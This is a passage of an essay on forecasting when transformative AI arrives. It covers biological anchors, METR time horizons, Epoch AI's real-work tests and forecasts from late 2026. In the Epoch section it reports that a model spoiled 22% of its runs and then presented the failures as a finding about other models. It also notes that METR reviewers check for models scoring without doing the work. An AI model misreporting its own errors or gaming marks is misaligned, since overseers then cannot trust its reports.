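| Medium horizon | The brain's computing speed | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The brain's computing speed | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animals' nervous systems since neurons evolved | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

The lifetime estimate starts from Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. Over a billion seconds, or about 32 years, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this by a factor of 1,000, partly because networks learn much less efficiently than children. For example, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes.

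Her three horizon hypotheses together get 65% of the probability. They all use the same formula:

training FLOP = F × H × N

F is the computation the model does per second when it runs at human speed. Cotra set it at about 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain, because engineers' designs might be less efficient than evolution's. N is the number of examples the model needs, which grows with the number of weights in the network. She estimated about 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. H is the horizon, the amount of experience needed to determine whether one attempt went well. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for learning to run a business.

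Cotra's medium horizon is typically 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds. Her estimate of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP implies about 10¹⁴ examples, since 10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 10¹⁴ is roughly 3 × 10³⁴. The short horizon is typically about half a minute and the long one about a year. The choice of horizon alone changes the estimate by a factor of ten million, and Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty. In these hypotheses, only the starting point for F comes from biology, while the way N grows with network size comes from experiments with artificial networks.

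The genome hypothesis assumes that training could search over something as compact as human DNA (about 750 million bytes) instead of adjusting every connection separately.

For the evolution estimate, Cotra had to guess how much computation all animals' nervous systems had done. She took nematodes, which are tiny worms, as typical because they are so numerous. About 10²¹ worms, each doing 10⁴ FLOP/s, together do 10²⁵ FLOP/s. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, somewhat less than a billion years, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

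Cotra expected this to be more than enough, because evolution wasn't optimized to save computation. But the sum covers only nervous systems, and repeating evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment. A later draft, *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, reviews the criticisms and offers an alternative estimate based on thermodynamics.

She also set the probability of needing less than 10²³ FLOP to zero and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷. DeepMind had already used about 10²³ FLOP on a program that plays the video game StarCraft, and if that were enough for a transformative AI, somebody would probably have built one already. These changes raised her lifetime estimate from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

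To turn these amounts into dates, Cotra projected how fast chips would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and companies would increase their spending. She estimated a 10% chance that training a transformative AI would be affordable by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, as Scott Alexander reported in *Biological Anchors* in 2022. Later that year, she moved the 50% date to 2040. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI systems help speed up AI research. This change moved the model's median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

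### Can a brain-based number give a date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the dialogue that also contains his argument about exact and noisy operations. He invented most of the lines he gives to Moravec and Open Philanthropy, so they aren't evidence of what either thought.

Yudkowsky argues that the arrival of AGI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph the first, but nobody could graph the other two. Studying the retina doesn't help with those, because a brain is evidence only of how much computation evolution's design uses.

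Yudkowsky says brains and computers use computation so differently that comparing how much they use is useless for forecasting AGI. He illustrates this with electricity. Nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with the 20 watts that a brain uses, because brains and computers also use energy very differently.

This is close to Ogilvy's argument, although Yudkowsky has no doubt that machines can overtake people. He accepts that computers and brains work by very different means, and concludes only that we can't use the brain to predict when that will happen.

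The electricity comparison is less convincing than it first appears. Extra watts make a computer more capable only if they power something useful, whereas extra training computation, along with enough data and weights, has quite reliably made networks more capable. Computation is therefore reasonable to forecast, even if the brain is a poor guide to how much is necessary.

Yudkowsky's argument about knowledge is stronger. Cotra allowed for better algorithms by assuming that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. He replied that if this rate had held in the past, researchers in 2006 could have matched any AI system of 2021 by using about 50 times as much computation. They could not have, because they didn't yet know how to train deep networks well. Some discoveries make possible what no affordable amount of computation could have done before, and assuming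 a steady rate of improvement leaves them out.

But Cotra's date might then be useful as an upper limit. If researchers keep finding methods that need less computing power, AGI should arrive before the method she assumes becomes affordable. In the dialogue, the imaginary Open Philanthropy asks how her date can be both uninformative and predictably too late. Yudkowsky concedes "some justice" in this and separates his claim that the biological estimate provides very little information from his belief that AGI will come sooner.

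Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy's work on the subject, defended the limit in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He says he agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful. He argues that once companies can afford to build a transformative AI by brute force, somebody will probably have built one, either that way or more cheaply. Cotra had made the same point. She expected her model to be too optimistic about the next few years, when data or testing might cause delays, and too pessimistic about the distant future, because by then researchers would probably have found another route.

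The limit holds only if brute force would work. Yudkowsky suspected that language models of the existing design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, even if scaled up to the size of a brain. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to that design was a strong candidate for transformative AI. Their main disagreement was about what trained networks can learn. Language models have since improved far beyond GPT-3, which favours Karnofsky's view. But developers have also changed how they train the models, so nobody has tested exactly the design that Yudkowsky doubted.

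Yudkowsky also cited Platt's law, the half-serious rule that forecasts always put human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's forecast fits it almost exactly. This is a reason for suspicion, but a thirty-year forecast made in 2020 might still be right, whatever earlier forecasters said.

### How the forecast has held up

Researchers can already check the growth rates behind the 2052 date, though nobody can judge the date itself yet. In 2025 John Crox compared the assumptions in Cotra's and Davidson's models with Epoch AI's data on what had happened. Scott Alexander discusses the results in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

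The comparison uses effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a developer uses twice as much computation as last year, and the new algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has quadrupled.

| Growth per year | Assumed in the models | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
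| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 follows from the other two assumptions, since 3.6 / 1.3 is about 2.8. Both parts of the forecast were too low, but the algorithms accounted for about three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale.

Alexander describes the distance to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of 10¹². That is roughly the gap between the 10²³ FLOP he gives for GPT-3 and Cotra's medium-horizon estimate. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the time needed is

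years = 12 / log₁₀ g

For g = 3.6 this is 12 / 0.556, or about 21.6 years, which gives a date of about 2042 when counted from 2020. For g = 10.7 it is 12 / 1.029, or about 11.7 years, which gives about 2032. Cotra's date was later than 2042 because she limited how far chips and algorithms could improve, and because some of her hypotheses required much more than 10³⁵ FLOP. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the result was AGI in 2030.

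Cotra had warned that algorithms were the weakest part of her work, writing that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

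That is an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she thought researchers would find it harder to improve efficiency on a broad task that nobody had yet achieved. Without that adjustment, effective compute in her forecast would have grown about 4.7 times a year, and growing by twelve orders of magnitude would have taken 18 years. So the adjustment explains only part of the error. Alexander's explanation for the rest is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few large gains left, while the most advanced systems still had plenty of room to improve.

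Alexander thinks the method did well apart from this. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more computation, as Cotra expected, and correcting one input brings the forecast close to what many experts were predicting in early 2026. He adds that removing the strangest anchors hardly changes the result, because the very high and very low ones cancel out.

Yudkowsky's defenders disagree. They say that averaging several estimates helps if each is a reasonable attempt with some random error, but not if the process that produced them is unsound. One of them imagined an economist whose best case for next year's growth was that aliens would share their technology and whose worst case was the Second Coming. Even if the two cancelled out, a prime minister would have good reason to distrust the economist's middle estimate. On this view, including the nematodes was a warning sign, because the number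 of worms in the soil has no obvious connection with how hard it is to build a mind.

The comparison with the economist is a fair warning about the anchors, but it doesn't fit the horizon hypotheses very well. Those hypotheses carry most of the probability, and experiments with networks support part of their estimates.

The defenders also say that AI has sped up partly because of the sort of change Yudkowsky predicted. In 2024, developers began training models to reason at length before answering, which improves answers but uses more computation each time the model runs. Cotra's model measured only the computation used in training. GPT-5 probably took at most about ten times as much computation to train as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each taken about 100 times as much as the one before.

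Alexander acknowledges the change but thinks it is too small to explain much of a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. Others defend Cotra by pointing out that long reasoning soon gets expensive, so developers can't keep increasing it as they have increased training. Whether the change counts as a new paradigm depends partly on how the term is defined. It matters more to forecasters that a model could become much more useful without a corresponding rise in the quantity Cotra was tracking.

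### Did the comparison with the brain cause the error?

The main error researchers have found so far in Cotra's forecast is that she underestimated how quickly engineers would improve their algorithms. That rate doesn't depend on whether neurons are noisy, analog or alive. Ogilvy's argument suggests a different reason these forecasts fail, which is that they treat brains and computers as the same kind of thing. But a critic who thinks brains do something computers can't would expect Cotra to have overestimated the pace of AI progress, and she underestimated it.

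Moravec's forecast went wrong partly because he compared a trained adult brain with an untrained machine and counted only the computation needed to run each. Forecasters can correct that mistake and still compare machines with the brain if they also count the computation needed for training.

Nobody has yet tested the anchors, but they still matter a great deal. The table below starts from 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and assumes constant growth, which is a simplification because companies can't increase their spending at the same rate forever.

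| Hypothesis | Years needed at 3.6 times a year | Years needed at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 9.0 | 4.9 |
| Short horizon | 14.4 | 7.8 |
| Genome | 18.8 | 10.2 |
| Medium horizon | 20.6 | 11.1 |
| Long horizon | 27.0 | 14.6 |
| Evolution | 32.4 | 17.5 |

Faster growth makes every date earlier and brings the dates closer together. The dates for the lifetime and evolution hypotheses are more than 23 years apart at the assumed rate, but less than 13 at the faster rate. At the faster rate, training should have passed the lifetime estimate in about 2025. Nothing on the scale of the industrial revolution had happened by then, which is some evidence that the lifetime estimate was too low. The dates for the other five hypotheses have not yet arrived.

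An error in the brain's computing speed would also be roughly squared in the training estimate, because a model that does more computation per second tends to have more weights and therefore needs more examples. Cotra estimated that a model doing ten times as much computation per second would take about 100 times as much computation to train. If the brain figure were wrong by a factor of 100, the training estimate would be wrong by a factor of about 10,000, which would move the date by about seven years at the growth rate she assumed and about four at the faster one. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's speed spans a factor of 10,000, so the uncertainty about the brain alone amounts to eight years or more at either growth rate.

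One of Cotra's checks on her method shows the assumption of a single scale most clearly. She reckoned that the AI models of 2020 should have been less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees, and she thought this was not obviously inconsistent with what people observed. But GPT-3 could write a passable essay, which no mouse can do, and couldn't find its way across a meadow as a bee does. How much computation a brain uses may be a rough guide to how hard its abilities are to reproduce, but forecasters can't use it to predict which abilities a machine will acquire first.

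## Forecasts that extrapolate measured performance

Forecasters can also work without reference to the brain, by measuring the performance of successive AI systems and extending the trend. The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, which METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, given as the time a skilled person takes. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

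### How METR measures a time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years' experience on average, but they come to each task with little background, like a new employee or a freelancer. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If three people finish in 1, 2 and 4 hours, the length is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or 2 hours. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses experts' estimates.

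The model then attempts every task six times, with tools for writing and running code. Reviewers check suspicious runs in case the model got the marks without doing the work. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. One way to write it is

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and METR chooses h and b to fit the results. When t equals h, P is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The value of b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and h is 16 hours, the model succeeds on 80% of 4-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon is 4 hours. Its 99% horizon would be about 10 minutes, though METR doesn't report horizons at that level because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

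Those figures are close to the real ones. As of October 2026, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the leading models' 50% horizon at 16 hours or more and their 80% horizon at three to four hours. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 131 days since 2023. A later fit gives 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. At that rate, horizons grow about sevenfold a year.

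Estimates of the longest horizons are very uncertain. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March she thought this was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly every task in the test. Metavert adds that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and reports that AI abilities "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

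### From a trend to a date

Suppose, to take round numbers, that the best model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and that horizons double every four months. The time until they reach a target is

months = 4 × log₂(target / 10)

A month's work is about 160 hours, or 16 times a 10-hour horizon, so reaching it takes four doublings. A year's work is about 2,000 hours, or 200 times that horizon, which takes about 7.6 doublings.

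| Target | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month's work (160 hours) | 16 months | 24 months |
| One year's work (2,000 hours) | 31 months | 46 months |

The forecast date is later for 80% reliability than for 50%. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so it reaches any target two doublings later, which is eight months in the first column.

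Errors in today's horizon matter less than errors in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A shift that large moves the date in the example by less than five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks. Those tasks would then look too short, and horizons would be growing faster than measured.

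Extrapolating a trend in time horizons is easier than choosing the horizon that counts as the target. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, used time horizons to predict when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. In August 2026 the group called this method serviceable but said it had "huge weaknesses". Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that nobody knows what horizon AI programmers would need to reach that point, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added that forecasters disagree about whether horizons will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increases, and that the answer can change the predicted date a great deal.

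### The assumptions that replace the racetrack

None of this requires brains and computers to work alike. Extrapolating time horizons does assume that tasks that take people longer are generally harder for machines too, and that the tasks METR has measured are a good guide to those it hasn't.

The difference in means is a reason to doubt the first assumption. A person might need half an hour to multiply two 20-digit numbers and a second to find the mug with no steam, but the multiplication is much easier for a computer. METR's own tasks show a milder version of this. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If human time were all that mattered, it should have had a roughly even chance on each of these tasks, so something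 else about them accounted for most of the difference in its results.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption by estimating how human time converts into difficulty for AI, using data from 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. A 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one, but outside that range difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The assumption holds reasonably well on average, at least for this kind of work, but often fails for individual tasks.

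The second assumption is weaker. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear success criteria that a program can check. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, and warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs. Many readers have drawn that conclusion from the graph anyway, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes.

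The way models learn makes the problem worse. METR uses tasks that a program can mark because they are practical to test on a large scale. Developers also train models on such tasks, because reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, works best with quick and unambiguous rewards. The test therefore contains a lot of the kind of work that training improves most. A person who can repair a complicated program has usually also learned to ask what the customer wanted, because people learn both on the same job. A model's ability to repair the program is much weaker evidence that it has learned to ask.

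### Work that a program can't mark

Epoch AI tried to avoid this problem by testing models on its own staff's work. The first round, in October 2026, tested six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*). People marked the results against the standard they expect from an employee, and a score of 100% meant Epoch AI could hand over the task. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

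In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that AI models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1, asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, included too much information, although it had plenty of examples to follow.

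A second round in November tested six newer models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. According to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of the six met the employee standard on any task.

The models may have earned their marks mostly on the easier parts, so the first round's average of 65% doesn't mean that they are two-thirds of the way to replacing the staff. The study is also small, and all its tasks come from one research organisation. It may also understate what models can do, because Epoch AI had removed a simple chart-making task after Fable 5.1 learned to do it acceptably most of the time. If the organisation removes each task that models master, models will always appear unable to do the work.

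METR's November update suggests the same thing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress on checkable tasks is still exponential, but that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), another Epoch AI study, gives the early answer "No".

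In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap between tests and real work by comparing horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's records of how AI performs inside the companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious objection to reading METR's horizon as a measure of ordinary research work, but its effect on forecast dates depends on whether the gap is changing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at 129 days each, real work would be about 21 months behind the tests. If the gap stayed the same size, every forecast would be about 21 months too early. Naam says the gap is growing, since OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicts. In that case, the error is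 larger for forecasts further ahead.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different case for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because after AI methods improve, companies still have to build useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little at first. The large gains took nearly 40 years, because owners had to rearrange whole factories around many small motors and train workers for the new layout.

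Narayanan and Kapoor also think exam scores exaggerate what AI can do in a profession. Passing the bar exam shows knowledge of the law, but lawyers' daily work isn't answering exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine or driving, because developers and regulators need evidence from real use.

In their essay, they also don't expect AI to do much better than trained people at predicting elections and similar events, particularly if the people work in teams with simple software. They think people are already near the limit of what anyone could predict from the available information. If so, a machine could not do much better, whatever method it used.

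Evidence that brains and computers work differently would hardly change the economic part of this argument. A hospital would have to test even an exact electronic copy of a doctor's brain before letting it treat patients. Working differently could slow adoption somewhat, because a machine that makes unfamiliar mistakes is harder to supervise. An experienced surgeon knows which mistakes a trainee is likely to make, but nobody expected the Go program KataGo to misjudge a ring of stones.

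The argument is weaker for AI research. A laboratory that builds a better programming assistant can use it the same day, without a regulator's permission, and its staff know more about the tool than any customer does. If AI speeds up research, its abilities could advance quickly while hospitals and law firms are still changing slowly. Factories may also be a poor comparison for software delivered over an existing internet connection, though a company still has to decide what to let the software do.

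### Copies that share what they learn

So far, the differences between how computers and brains work have mostly been a reason to expect machines to do worse than their test scores suggest. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks these differences could also help machines overtake people.

In 2022 Hinton described what he called mortal computation. A learning system that adapts to the quirks of its own hardware, as a brain does, can use cheap, imprecise parts and very little power. But its connection strengths are useless in any other hardware, so its knowledge is lost when its hardware dies. It can pass on its knowledge only by example or explanation, and the learner has to work out its own connection strengths. Digital computers are more expensive and use more energy, but they follow their instructions exactly, so the same connection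 strengths work on any suitable machine.

Copies of a model can also merge what they learn. Suppose a certain weight is 0.50 in two copies. One copy trains on medical texts, which would raise the weight by 0.02, while the other trains on legal texts, which would lower it by 0.01. The computers average the two changes and set the weight to 0.505 in both copies. After they do this for every weight, each copy has learned something from texts that only the other was trained on. Developers already train large models this way, on thousands of chips at once. Two people can't do it, because no synapse in one brain corresponds to a particular synapse in another.

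Speech is far slower. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.6 trillion bits. At about one bit per letter, a person talking at normal speed conveys roughly 1,000 bits a minute, so 1.6 trillion bits would take about 3,000 years of continuous talking. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since a model's weights don't hold 1.6 trillion bits of useful knowledge and a listener can work out a lot from a short hint. But even a thousandth as many bits would take about three years.

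By 2023 Hinton had come to suspect that digital intelligence might be the better kind. His argument relies on computers' ability to share weights, which they can do because they are exact and their software is separate from their hardware. Ogilvy cited both properties in the column as reasons not to put computers on the same track as people.

A machine has other advantages over a person. Engineers can save its state before a difficult step and return to it if the step fails. They can run a hundred attempts at once and keep the best, if they have a way to recognise it. Genewein and colleagues emphasise advantages like these that grow with computing power, and their figures show how quickly the growth could happen. They estimate that effective compute increases about tenfold a year. If that continued for ten years, it would have grown by a factor of 10¹⁰, enough to run more copies for every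 one running today than there are people on Earth. They also work out a more cautious case, in which the cost of running a given AI workload falls fourfold a year. A job that costs $1 billion now would then cost

$1,000,000,000 / 4⁶ ≈ $244,000

after six years, and a little under $1,000 after ten.

Because trained models can be copied, forecasts need to account for how quickly a machine could spread after it first matches people at a job. Training a surgeon takes more than ten years, and each new surgeon needs the same training. Once a model can do some kind of desk work well enough, its developer can supply as many copies as there are chips to run them. The first machine to reach the human level in a job could therefore change the whole occupation within a few years, even if it is only a little better than an average worker.

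Copying has disadvantages too. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, as happened with KataGo. Von Neumann's majority vote would help little, because three copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Anyone who steals the weights also gets a working copy of the model. Digital computing needs expensive chips and a lot of electricity, and there may not be enough of either for Genewein and colleagues' larger numbers.

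### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and held about fifteen interviews.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster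 growth in training computation didn't explain the speed-up, and found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But no discovery about how brains work could overturn them, because METR compared Anthropic's progress with the company's own past progress. The greater risk is that the index overstates how much research has improved, because it rewards the well-specified tasks that models learn most easily.

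Five days later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They mean a system so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to dominance, before 2028.

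Their main reason is METR's assessment, from which they infer that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That is about what one gets by attributing 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest version of their model had given a speed-up of that size by November 2026 a chance of less than 4%. They then tried several methods:

- Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027.
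- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gives late 2027.
- Extending staff members' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of their existing model that match a speed-up of 1.7 gives a median of February 2027.

The agreement among these dates is less impressive than it seems, because all the methods draw on a short period of unusually fast progress, much of it at one company. The last method also still uses a model that had just made a serious error, and the group has not settled on an explanation for it.

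Evidence that computers and brains work differently would matter here only if it showed that models can't acquire some skill the research requires. That skill is most likely to be judgement about which experiments are worth running, where Epoch AI and METR both found models weak. The group's dates are too early if training on checkable tasks doesn't improve that judgement, but they are unaffected if models choose good experiments by a method no scientist uses. The forecast about virtually all tasks is more vulnerable, because it requires progress in AI research to carry over to tasks that look nothing like it.

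Others expect a slower pace. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI was two to three years away, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). In February, AI failed every task that Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave it from his own job, but he forecast that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's main effects to take decades. Naam thinks the steepest forecasts are badly wrong because they rely on tests. His own case relies on company records of finished work, so it would be just as strong if language models turned out to work exactly like brains.

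The AI Futures Project's forecast will be the first of these that anyone can check. If Anthropic and OpenAI still employ large teams of human researchers to advance their models at the end of 2027, and there has been no deliberate slowdown, the project's predicted date for a superhuman AI researcher will have been too early.
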